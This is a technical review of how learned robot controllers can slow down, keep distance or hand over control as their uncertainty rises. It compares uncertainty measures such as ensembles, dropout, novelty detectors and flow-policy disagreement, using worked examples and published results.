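# Scaling a robot's caution to the uncertainty of its predictions

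## Graded caution and the uncertainty it responds to

Under uncertainty-scaled caution, a robot that makes decisions using machine learning behaves more carefully, by degrees, as its predictions become less reliable, while the same learned software keeps controlling it. Most of the research concerns mobile robots that have to avoid collisions. For example, a delivery robot in an office building was trained in hallways with plain walls and right-angle turns. It rounds blind corners at speed in such hallways because the floor beyond a corner was nearly always free in its training data. When it enters a corridor with glass walls and a polished floor, it could carry on as before. It could slow down, keep more distance from whatever it detects, or commit to a smaller movement before looking again. It could also hand control to a simpler program or a person, or stop.

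Uncertainty-scaled caution (graded caution, for short) takes the form of slowing down, keeping more distance or taking smaller steps, all of which a robot can do by degrees. Handing over control and stopping are switching responses. Once some measurement crosses a threshold, another controller replaces the learned one or the robot halts.

### What the robot predicts, and how the prediction can fail

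A learned policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. Engineers fit it to data instead of writing it by hand. Some policies output a steering command directly. Others first make an explicit prediction, such as the probability that driving straight ahead for the next second ends in a collision, and a planner then picks the action. The planner often uses model predictive control, in which the robot compares many candidate action sequences, executes the first step of the best-scoring one, and plans again from its next observation.

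Lütjens, Everett and How, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, built a planner of this kind for a simulated robot that has to get past a pedestrian. Each candidate is a straight line with a heading and a speed, and its cost is

cost = w₁ · Var(p) + w₂ · E(p) + w₃ · t

Here p is the predicted collision probability, which the robot computes many times with slightly different networks. E(p) is the average of those predictions, Var(p) is their variance (how widely they scatter), and t is the estimated time to the goal. The weight w₁ acts as a caution gain, which sets how much the behaviour changes for a given rise in uncertainty.

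As an invented example, suppose that passing close to an unfamiliar cart and swinging wide around it both have an average collision probability of 0.05. The close pass takes 4 seconds and its predictions have a variance of 0.02; the wide pass takes 5 seconds with a variance of 0.001. With w₁ = 0, w₂ = 100 and w₃ = 1, the close pass has a cost of 9 and the wide pass 10, so the robot takes the close pass. Raising w₁ to 100 changes the costs to 11 and 10.1, so it takes the wide pass.

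The variance in this formula represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data and which more data would reduce. In the glass corridor example, a few thousand images of glass corridors would probably fix the problem. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the situation itself, so more data would not reduce it. Lütjens and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who may turn left or right. Caution may be appropriate in both situations, but a policy trained on thousands of pedestrians can be correct in giving even odds on left and right, whereas the odds predicted in the glass corridor are suspect.

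An observation unlike those in the training data is called an out-of-distribution input. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note that the field has no agreed definition of the term, and they describe two ways of thinking about it. The first is to compare whole populations of data. For example, when a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images flies at night, the inputs have shifted even though the right answer for any given image has not. The second is to consider where a particular model is competent. A model can fail on a rare input even when the world has not changed, because its finite training set held too few examples of that kind.

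The second view seems more useful for building a cautious robot. The robot has to respond to one observation at a time, and the strangeness of an observation doesn't by itself determine whether the robot should be more cautious. A new carpet colour may be well outside the training data and still leave the collision predictions accurate. Sinha and colleagues make a related point when they judge a model's competence by its effect on the wider system, such as how well a drone lands.

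### Why a network's own confidence is a poor trigger

The easiest measure of reliability to obtain is one that many networks already produce. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Engineers call the largest of these the network's confidence. Confidence often fails to drop on unfamiliar inputs, so it is an unreliable signal for when to slow the robot down.

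Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) worked out a reason for this overconfidence in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU networks, a very common type, are built from units that pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that stretches to infinity, where it stays. The scores there change at steady but different rates, so the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit. Softmax turns this growing gap into a probability that approaches 100%, even if no training example is anywhere near the input. For example, if one score grows as 2a and its only rival as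 a, where a is the multiplier, the confidence is 73% at a = 1 and above 99.99% at a = 10.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't remove the problem because the gap still grows. Withholding the network's answer when its confidence is low doesn't remove it either, because its confidence is high in these cases.

The theorem assumes inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly cover a robot's camera images. To measure confidence on images, Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 95% on familiar kinds of photograph and 80% on the house numbers, though none of its possible answers was correct for them. A confidence threshold separates the two sets poorly, because the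 cutoff that accepts 95% of the familiar photographs also accepts 78% of the house numbers.

They also tried to fix this by training the network to give low confidence on images of noise. The share of house numbers that passed the cutoff fell to 12%, but the share stayed at 71% for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs that look much more like the training images. This is worrying for robotics, where a dangerous input may well look like an ordinary one (for example, a glass wall with a hallway visible behind it).

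According to *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020), classifiers that judge whether terrain is passable for a robot also tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar samples, which can lead to catastrophic failure in unknown environments. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested whether the action scores of simulated robots' policies predicted a collision within the next three movements as the robots followed written directions through buildings. They used the AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a signal ranks a moment before a collision as riskier than a harmless moment, with 0.5 equivalent to random guessing. Signals from the policies' scores had AUROCs from 0.301 to 0.673, and the direction of the association varied between policies. Clearance computed from a depth camera had AUROCs from 0.759 to 0.832 on the main benchmark.

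This isn't quite a test of uncertainty estimates, because the scores rank actions for following an instruction. Pham and colleagues also acknowledge that the networks' hidden layers might hold better information about risk. Still, the result is evidence against using whatever number the policy outputs. A better signal has to come from disagreement among several networks (an ensemble), the spread of one network's outputs when random units are switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.

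### Switching to a safe controller

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used a separate detector to switch their robot to a safer behaviour in unfamiliar places. The robot steers by camera using a deep network. A second network, called an autoencoder, compresses each image and then tries to rebuild it. It does this well for the kinds of image it was trained on and badly for others, so a large rebuilding error marks an image as novel. The robot then reverts to a safe prior behaviour that doesn't depend on the deep network having had the right training. The robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy in familiar types of environment. In novel ones it fell back on the cautious behaviour and collected training data so that they could become familiar.

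They preferred a separate detector because they thought ensembles and dropout might not efficiently give accurate uncertainty estimates on inputs very different from the training data. That objection applies to much of the work on graded caution, which relies on those methods.

The general pattern, called the Simplex architecture, is older than deep learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple, verifiable backup. A monitor watches both and switches to the backup when the system nears an unsafe region. Engineers can then leave the neural network unproven, because they only have to show that the backup is safe and that the monitor switches to it in time. This is a much smaller job, though not a trivial one when the monitor is itself a learned novelty detector. If the detector is an autoencoder and it reconstructs the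 glass corridor accurately, the switch never happens and the proof about the backup doesn't help.

Switching has drawbacks even when the monitor works. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that the rule for when to switch needs a new design for each use case. The backup also limits where the learned controller may go, because it can recover the robot only from certain states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, observe that the learned controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify that set of states. If they can certify only a small part of it, the robot switches to the backup early and often. Sometimes no good backup exists. Lütjens and colleagues raise this problem for crowds, where a safety controller would need to understand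 how pedestrians and robots make way for each other, which is what the learned policy was for.

Abrupt switching is another problem, because a robot that repeatedly switches between controllers near an obstacle behaves differently from how it would under either one alone. Pham and colleagues built a guard that blocks a forward step when depth or the robot's own movement history predicts a collision, turns the robot, takes one step and gives control back. In simulations where contact stops the robot, the guard cut colliding steps by 62 to 98% and raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five policies. The guard was worth having overall, but the number of separate contacts rose for three of the five policies, in one case from 3.4 to 6.3 per run, because each intervention broke one long push against an obstacle into several short bumps.

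### Why a gradual handover can be worse than a sudden one

An obvious way to soften the switch is to average the two controllers, with more weight on the safe one as uncertainty rises. People who work on shared control, where a human and a robot steer together, have studied this under the name of linear blending. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, writes the blended command as

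u = K₁u₁ + K₂u₂, with K₁ + K₂ = 1

where u₁ and u₂ are the two commands and K₁ and K₂ their weights. A hard switch is the special case in which one weight is always 1 and the other 0, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes.

The average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. Lütjens and colleagues describe a pedestrian standing in front of a robot, where the learned policy would pass her on the left and the safety controller on the right. If one steers 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right, equal weights send the robot straight ahead. Tuning the weights more finely won't fix this, because any gradual shift from one controller to the other includes steering straight ahead. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the set of safe commands as nonconvex, meaning that two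 points can lie inside it while the line between them runs outside. Simulations in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) produced such crashes even with a nearly optimal human at the controls, when two collision-free inputs pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle and their blend hit it.

Graded caution can avoid this because it has only one controller. A robot that slows down along its chosen path does not average headings, and the planner with the variance penalty picks one candidate and discards the rest. Richter's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, shows that even a return to safe prior behaviour can work inside a single planner. Conventional planners confine a robot to the known part of its map. Richter replaced that fixed constraint with an estimated collision probability,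 which relies on training data in familiar situations and reverts to a cautious prior assumption in novel ones. The prediction changes with familiarity, but one planner still chooses the path. The robot navigated without collisions at up to twice the speed of conventional planners.

### What grading leaves in place

The drawback of this smoothness is that a policy that may be wrong stays in control of the robot. Safety then depends on the uncertainty estimate rising when it should, and sometimes it doesn't. Lütjens and colleagues trained a robot among simulated pedestrians who cooperate in avoiding collisions, and tested it among pedestrians who don't. The measured uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the policy may have generalised well enough that the new pedestrians weren't really novel to it, or that dropout may have been overconfident. The robot needed extra caution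 only if the second explanation is right, and in that case it got none. A switch that relied on the same estimate would not have triggered either, but a switch that does trigger hands control to a different controller.

Even when the uncertainty estimate rises, more caution may not change where the robot ends up. Suppose the delivery robot is 2 metres from a glass wall that its policy predicts to be open floor. At 1 metre per second, it hits the glass in 2 seconds. At half that speed it has 4 seconds, and can turn away if a door handle or reflection comes into view in that time and corrects the prediction. If nothing new comes into view, it still hits the glass, but with a quarter of the energy, which may be an acceptable failure. If there were a stairwell instead of the glass and nothing corrected the prediction, slowing down would only delay the fall by 2 seconds.

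A robot that moved slowly through every corridor, familiar or not, would gain the same 2 seconds. A robot that scales its caution to uncertainty therefore has to crash less than a reckless robot and also do better than a constant-caution baseline, which is equally careful everywhere. The question for the experiments is whether, compared with that baseline, scaling caution to uncertainty prevents failures, makes them less severe or only delays them.

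## Choosing a measure of uncertainty

Scaling a robot's caution to its uncertainty works better than constant caution only if the uncertainty estimate rises where the robot is about to fail and stays low elsewhere. The estimate also has to be ready before the next movement, usually within a fraction of a second. The available measures differ in how well they meet these requirements, and some can trigger an alarm but can't help the robot choose a path.

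### Disagreement among networks

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict collisions for a small drone and a model car. The network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and outputs the probability that the robot will hit something while carrying them out.

To estimate how far to trust that probability, they used bootstrapping, a way of building an ensemble. From a training set of, say, 10,000 clips, they would draw 10,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some clips turn up several times, and about 37% don't turn up at all. They repeated the draw to make several training sets and trained a separate network on each, with its own random starting weights. The average of the networks' outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty.

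Common situations appear in all of the training sets, so the networks agree about them. A rare situation may appear in only some of the sets, and networks trained without it can make different predictions. If a situation appears in none of them, the networks may still disagree because they started from different weights, but they won't necessarily. Agreement about a situation very unlike the training data is therefore weak evidence of safety.

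The main drawback is the amount of computation. Before each movement, Kahn and colleagues' drone compares 190 possible straight flights at different angles and speeds. With the 50 networks they used in simulation, that makes at least 9,500 predictions per decision. The real robots had to decide in real time, so they used five networks, which give only a rough estimate. If the outputs followed a bell curve, a standard deviation computed from five networks would typically be off by about a third, compared with a tenth for 50.

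Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Each pass switches off a random share of the units (20% in the simulations), and the spread of the predictions over many passes is the measure of uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues warn that dropout underestimates uncertainty. All the passes use the same trained weights, so their predictions may well share the same mistake.

They combined bootstrapping and dropout by training each bootstrapped network with dropout. To get one sample, the robot picks a network, switches off a random set of its units and runs it. Dropout takes little extra computation and adds variation to an ensemble that is too small on its own.

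A single network that outputs a variance alongside its prediction requires even less computation. Kahn and colleagues rejected this option because such a network learns its variance only from the training data. It can learn how noisy the outcomes are in that data, but it is not guaranteed to output a high variance on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why to measure the spread before the sigmoid

A collision predictor ends with a sigmoid, a function that turns a raw score y, called a logit, into a probability:

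probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ)

The sigmoid converts a logit of 0 to a probability of 50% and a logit of −5 to 0.7%. Its curve is almost flat at both ends, so large differences between very negative logits become tiny differences in probability. Kahn and colleagues therefore measure the networks' disagreement before applying the sigmoid.

Suppose five networks output logits of −9, −7, −5, −3 and −1. Their standard deviation is 2.8, which is a wide disagreement. The sigmoid turns these logits into probabilities of 0.01%, 0.09%, 0.7%, 4.7% and 27%, which have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the logits had the same spread, the standard deviation of the probabilities would be 0.39 with the logits centred on 0 instead of −5, and 0.003 with them centred on −9.

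The networks disagree equally in all three cases, but the spread of their probabilities is smallest where their average prediction is that the path is clear. A robot that used this spread to measure uncertainty would therefore appear most certain where misplaced confidence causes a crash. The cost formula of Lütjens and colleagues uses the variance of the probabilities, so it has the same problem.

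Kahn and colleagues instead compute a pessimistic probability:

pessimistic probability = sigmoid(mean logit + λ × standard deviation of the logits)

Here λ is the caution gain. For the five logits above, λ = 0 gives 0.7%, λ = 1 gives 10% and λ = 2 gives 66%. If all five logits had been within 0.2 of −5, λ = 2 would give only about 0.9%.

Applying the sigmoid last in this formula avoids needless caution when the networks differ only in how close to zero they put the probability of a collision. For example, five logits with the same spread around −12 give a pessimistic probability of 0.2% at λ = 2. A planner that penalised the logit variance directly would be needlessly cautious there.

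### Unfamiliar images and unfamiliar obstacles

Richter and Roy detected novelty using an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. This method needs one extra network and one pass, but it doesn't involve the collision predictor or require examples of failure. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* points out that a robot can gather many safe examples, but collecting unsafe ones means provoking failures that may damage it.

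The four-legged robot in that work walked through a park, a forest and farmland for about 2.5 hours, and image patches from the places where its feet landed served as safe training examples. The researchers compared several detectors at a new site in sunshine, rain and twilight, on wet ground and near a controlled fire. The best one used a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable a patch is given the safe examples. With colour, depth and surface direction as inputs, its AUROC was above 0.95.

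This detector treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe. That seems reasonable for a patch of ground the robot is about to step on, but less so for a whole camera image, most of which may be irrelevant to whether the robot will crash. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) wanted a robot that ignores a new wall colour but becomes uncertain in front of an unfamiliar obstacle.

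Their method uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a range of possible codes instead of a single one. The robot draws several codes from this range and decodes each into an image that resembles its training data. It then runs the collision predictor on every rebuilt image and measures the spread of the predicted times to collision. If only the wall colour is new, the rebuilt images may differ in colour but have the same layout, so the predictions agree. If the corridor contains a strange object, the rebuilt images may show different things in its place, and the predictions spread out.

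They tested this on recorded drives. A simulated car met new wall and floor textures in one test and unfamiliar traffic cones in another. The real-world test used a model car, with 53,018 short movements from one building for training and 29,138 from another for testing. Under their rule, the car calls for human help when the mean predicted time to collision, minus β times its standard deviation, falls below 2 seconds. They assumed that help always prevents the crash. Raising β makes the car call more often, so they could adjust β to compare the methods at the same share of autonomous driving time.

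In both simulations, the predictors did better with the rebuilding step than without it, although with the cones this was mainly true when the car drove itself most of the time. The real car's results in the new building were as follows.

| Basis for calling for help | Crashes averted at 50% autonomy | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the image alone | 23.6% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| One network, fixed margin | 85.3% | 64.9% | 50.7% |
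| Dropout | 82.0% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with rebuilt images | 91.4% | 76.6% | 64.0% |

Image novelty averted 8.8% of crashes, which is worse than chance, since a car that called for help at random 20% of the time should avert roughly 20%. Adding novelty to the single network's rule cut the share of crashes averted at 80% autonomy from 64.9% to 35.5%. McAllister and colleagues found that the novelty scores of images from the two buildings overlapped considerably, so novelty was a poor way to tell even which building the car was in.

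The single network's rule subtracts the same number of seconds everywhere, so it is a kind of constant-caution baseline. The ensemble averted 10.4 percentage points more crashes than this baseline at 80% autonomy and 14.5 points more at 90%. Some of that gain may come from the ensemble's better average prediction rather than its spread, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. Calling for help is also a switching response, so the test measures how well each score identifies dangerous moments, not whether slowing down would have been enough.

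Rebuilding the images raised the ensemble's result by 1.3 points at 80% autonomy and lowered it by 1.2 at 90%. The evidence therefore supports the principle of scoring what matters to the task more strongly than it supports rebuilding images to do so. An ensemble of collision predictors already filters out some irrelevant novelty, because its members disagree only when something changes their collision predictions.

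The rebuilding step also carries a risk. McAllister and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out features that hardly varied in the training data and replace them with familiar ones. This helps when the robot meets a new carpet, but it could also replace a glass wall with open floor. In the example they show, uncertainty did rise when a cone came into view, but they don't guarantee that it will for other obstacles.

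Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use the robot's performance, rather than the appearance of its surroundings, to detect unfamiliar environments. They train a policy with a guaranteed bound on its performance in environments like the training ones. If the robot violates that bound in a new place, that is evidence that the place is out of distribution. The method ignores harmless changes by design, but it can't provide evidence until the robot has performed badly. It is therefore better suited to deciding whether to keep using a robot in a building than to making decisions about the next second of driving.

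### One score for the scene or one for each action

A score for the whole image doesn't help a planner choose between paths. If an image has a reconstruction error of 0.8 and the planner adds this to the cost of every candidate path, the path with the lowest cost stays the same. The robot could use the score to lower its speed, but the score wouldn't make it favor the familiar side of the corridor.

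Kahn and colleagues' predictor takes the planned movements as an input, so the ensemble produces a separate uncertainty for each candidate movement. The networks may all predict that the floor to the left is free but give different predictions about the cart on the right, in which case the planner can go left without slowing down much. The uncertainty can also reveal unfamiliar movements, such as a sharp turn at a speed absent from the training data. McAllister and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that planned actions always resemble those in training.

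A robot can use novelty to plan its path if it computes novelty for small areas. The four-legged robot's detector scores each part of the image separately and uses depth measurements to place the scores on a map, so a planner can route the robot around unfamiliar ground.

*Fisher-Preserving Guidance* (Ren, Bi and colleagues, 2026) scores the several possible movements that a diffusion policy generates by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The score measures how much a finished movement would change if the features computed from the camera images changed slightly. It needs no retraining, and the last four to six noise-removal steps account for more than 90% of it. However, a policy can be insensitive to small changes and still be wrong. If a glass wall looks like open floor from every nearby position, the planned movement will be stable and will lead into the glass.

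### Epistemic or total uncertainty

Total uncertainty includes both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. One common way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part.

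For example, suppose two networks both give a 50% chance of collision. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric because the networks agree. If one network gives 1% and the other 99%, the average is again 50% and the total is again 1 bit, but about 0.92 bits are epistemic.

For a collision predictor, epistemic uncertainty is the more useful part to add to the cost. A 50% chance of collision already raises a path's cost through the average probability, so penalizing total uncertainty would count the same risk twice.

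The distinction matters even more for policies that output actions directly. Many recent policies for robot arms use flow matching to generate an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The policy starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a chunk. A network called the velocity field sets the direction and size of each shift, based on the camera images, the instruction and the half-finished chunk. If half of the human demonstrators reached around a cup to the left and half to the right, a perfectly trained policy will go left half the time and right half the time. Its chunks will have high entropy even though all of them are fine.

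Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, isolate the epistemic part by comparing velocity fields. They fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. To score a situation, they start from random numbers and follow one policy's shifts. At each step they evaluate both velocity fields on the same half-finished chunk and compute

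disagreement = s / (1 − s) × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

where v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities and s is the progress from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (finished chunk). The weight is 1 at the halfway point and 9 at s = 0.9, so late differences count most. The score is the average over the steps, over several random starts and over which policy leads. Two policies that both split evenly between left and right have the same velocity field, so their disagreement is zero.

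They compared this score with six others on ten long household tasks for a simulated arm, using three different policies. Each result is a rank correlation, where 1 means that tasks with higher uncertainty always had lower success rates. Correlations for velocity disagreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. Those for the entropy of the action chunks, a measure of total uncertainty, ranged from −0.29 to 0.31, so one policy tended to succeed more often on tasks with higher entropy. The distance between actions that the two policies generated independently did somewhat better, at −0.12 to 0.50, but it also mixes real disagreement with harmless variety.

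Römer and colleagues also tested whether the scores detect failures under changed conditions, such as new camera viewpoints or fruit in the background. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. Velocity disagreement reached 72%, 8 percentage points above the next best method. It avoided flagging 81% of the successful runs, compared with only 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar observations. This agrees with McAllister and colleagues' result for image novelty, though Römer and colleagues tested much newer policies.

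On the real robot, the two-policy score added 89 milliseconds to each decision. A reduced version added only 32 but lowered balanced accuracy from 73% to 70%. Using four policies raised balanced accuracy to 78% but added 251 milliseconds, which made each decision take about 2.5 times as long. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves. Both policies start from the same pretrained network, so they may share mistakes, which a score based on their disagreement can't detect.

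Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, need only one network. Their method, UA-Flow, adds a second output that predicts the variance of each velocity, meaning the expected gap between the learned velocity and the true one. The policy then carries this variance through the steps:

new variance ≈ old variance + (σ × Δt)² + 2 × Δt × covariance

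Here σ is the predicted standard deviation of the velocity and Δt is the step size. The covariance term accounts for whether the flow amplifies or shrinks errors from earlier steps. Summing over a finished chunk gives its uncertainty. In image generation, the method increased computation by 24% to 36%.

The training includes a correction meant to keep the variance from including ordinary variety in the data, so the score is closer to epistemic than to total uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues' objection still applies, because the network learns its variance from the training data alone. The score did rise as images got further from real photographs, but the network had generated those images itself, so this is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar inputs would be.

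### Checking that a score predicts failure

A developer can test an uncertainty score on recorded runs before letting it control anything. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar et al., 2026) uses a risk–coverage curve, which keeps only the least uncertain runs and plots their failure rate (the risk) against the share of runs kept (the coverage). A useless score gives about the same risk at every coverage, while a perfect one gives zero risk until the kept share includes every success. The area between a score's curve and the perfect curve measures how well the score ranks the runs, with zero being best.

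The paper's own score is nearly perfect, at 0.0024 for one of the navigation agents tested. However, its inputs include how much of the distance to the goal remained at the end of the run, and a run counts as a success if it ends within 1 metre of the target. The score therefore partly restates the outcome. A fair check uses only what the robot knows when it has to choose its speed or path.

Lao Beyer and Karaman ran this kind of check on Push-T, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Out of 1,000 runs, they aborted any run as soon as the uncertainty of an action chunk exceeded a threshold, and counted the successes among the rest. The last column below is calculated from their figures and assumes that every row describes the same 1,000 runs.

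| Threshold | Runs discarded | Success among runs kept | Success the discarded runs would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.7% | – |
| 0.0100 | 79 | 63.3% | 56% |
| 0.0050 | 292 | 66.8% | 53% |
| 0.0025 | 629 | 77.6% | 54% |
| 0.0010 | 878 | 91.0% | 59% |

The strictest threshold raised success from 62.7% to 91.0%, but it discarded 87.8% of the runs, and about 516 of those 878 would have succeeded. A very low score is informative, since runs that stayed below 0.001 throughout rarely failed. A high score is a poor predictor of failure, since even the 79 runs with the highest scores would have succeeded 56% of the time, not far below the 62.7% for all runs.

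A robot that slowed down in proportion to this score would mostly do so in runs that would have gone well anyway. It might make more sense for the robot to move slowly by default and speed up only when the score is very low. Lao Beyer and Karaman call the result preliminary, and run length may account for part of it, because a longer run has more chances to cross the threshold. Darabi and colleagues warn that failure predictors can exploit a link between failure and run length.

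Push-T may simply be a hard case. Balanced accuracy at the 0.0025 threshold works out to about 62%, and Römer and colleagues report 64% for velocity disagreement on the same task with a different policy. They note that some situations look simple but are difficult because of how objects behave on contact, and an uncertainty score may not reflect that difficulty.

If the ranking holds up, the developer still has to decide which values count as high. A common tool for this is conformal prediction. It uses the scores of past runs to set a threshold that new runs under the same conditions will exceed no more often than a chosen rate. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* applies it to the epistemic uncertainty of a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next. Römer and colleagues set their thresholds from 20 successful runs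 per simulated task and 10 per real one. The lowest false-alarm rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is about 5% with 20 runs and about 9% with 10.

This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions but puts no limit on how many failures the score will miss in unfamiliar ones. The recorded runs therefore need to include the changes the robot is likely to meet, such as new buildings, new lighting and people who behave differently. Lütjens and colleagues had to test their robot among uncooperative pedestrians to learn that its uncertainty estimate didn't rise around them.

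## Setting speed from uncertainty

A robot can use an uncertainty score to limit its speed. How much it should slow down depends on its stopping distance and on how hard it would hit something if it couldn't stop in time.

### Stopping distance and impact energy

A robot that detects an obstacle keeps moving at full speed while it processes the image and sends the brake command. Only then does it start to slow down. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its braking deceleration, it covers

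stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Suppose the delivery robot reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.55 metres to stop from 1 m/s and 3.15 metres from 3 m/s, so tripling the speed makes the stopping distance almost six times as long.

Now let d be the distance out to which the robot's predictions are reliable. The highest speed from which it can stop within that distance is

maximum speed = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t

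The robot may drive at about 3.4 m/s if its predictions are reliable to 4 metres, but at only about 1.5 m/s if they are reliable to 1 metre. The energy of an impact grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at 3.4 m/s has more than five times the energy of one at 1.5 m/s.

With these numbers, scaling the speed can save time over constant caution. Suppose a 40-metre corridor has 5 metres of unfamiliar floor, where predictions are reliable up to 1 metre ahead, and up to 4 metres ahead elsewhere. Ignoring the time it takes to change speed, a robot that slows down only for the unfamiliar stretch needs about 14 seconds. A robot that drives at 1.5 m/s throughout is equally careful on that stretch but needs 27 seconds.

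The uncertainty scores in use aren't in metres, so a developer has to convert them. One way is to group recorded runs into bands by score and measure, for each band, how far ahead the predicted free floor was actually free in, say, 99% of cases. That distance is d for the band. The conversion holds only for conditions like those in the recordings.

The braking deceleration is uncertain too. In *Fast, Safe, and Proactive Runtime Planning and Control of Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, Glaubit, Kleeman and colleagues (2021) simulated a wheeled robot with a top speed of 2 m/s on surfaces of different friction. They used the measured stopping distances to set how far ahead it looked, from 2.5 metres on surfaces with good grip to 15 metres on the most slippery. If the delivery robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s² on a wet polished floor, its speed limit for a reliable distance of 4 metres falls from 3.4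 to 1.9 m/s, even though its collision predictions are as good as before.

The formula also assumes the obstacle stays still. The robot takes about 2 seconds to stop from 3.4 m/s, and a person walking towards it covers nearly 3 metres in that time.

### A speed limit that falls as the score rises

The simplest way to connect uncertainty to speed is a direct rule that lowers the planner's requested speed without changing the planner itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) applies such a rule to a driverless race car that competes on tracks marked with traffic cones. A network uses the camera image to classify the road ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right, and the rule sets the speed from the entropy of its prediction.

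| Entropy of the classification | Share of the requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% |

With seven classes, the entropy can't exceed 2.81 bits. (The thresholds only make sense in bits, because the maximum in nats, the other common unit, is 1.95.) The rule slows the car only when the network is close to guessing. If the network split its probability evenly between four of the seven classes, the entropy would be 2 bits and the car would still drive at full speed.

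On an ordinary lap, the adjusted speed matched the requested speed for about the first 35 seconds, then dipped before harder turns. In the tightest sections, the car almost stopped. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the adjusted speed stayed well below the requested speed for much of the run. Manchingal and colleagues don't report how many cones the car hit or how often it left the track, with or without the rule, and they don't compare the rule with driving more slowly throughout. The test shows that the score can control a real car's speed in real time, but not that this prevents failures.

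The classifier's entropy is only indirect evidence about whether the planned path is correct, because the car finds its path from the positions of the cones and uses the classifier only to adjust its speed. Larger errors also don't always come with higher entropy. When the network mistook a hard right turn for a medium right, its average entropy was 2.45, which would cut the speed to 60%. When it mistook a hard right for an easy left, a worse error, the average was 2.31, which would cut the speed only to 80%. These averages may come from very few images, since the whole test set had 184.

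Two features of the rule would be easy to improve. First, a rise in entropy from 2.39 to 2.41 cuts the speed from 80% to 60%, so a noisy score can make the car jerk. A continuous curve would avoid this, except at the final stop, which is a switching response. Second, the rule takes a percentage of the planner's requested speed, so the car can drive faster with very uncertain predictions (6 m/s if the planner requested 10) than with confident ones (5 m/s if it requested 5). A limit in metres per second, calculated from the stopping distance, wouldn't depend on the requested speed.

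A harder problem is that a single speed limit for the whole scene ignores direction. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the team's earlier software for a full-size off-road vehicle. The software lowered its speed limit when hazards were close or numerous, as a stand-in for uncertainty about how the vehicle would move. The team found these rules hard to tune, poorly suited to new environments and too conservative, partly because they could not easily account for direction. A ditch running alongside the vehicle is less urgent than one straight ahead, but a limit based on distance treats them alike.

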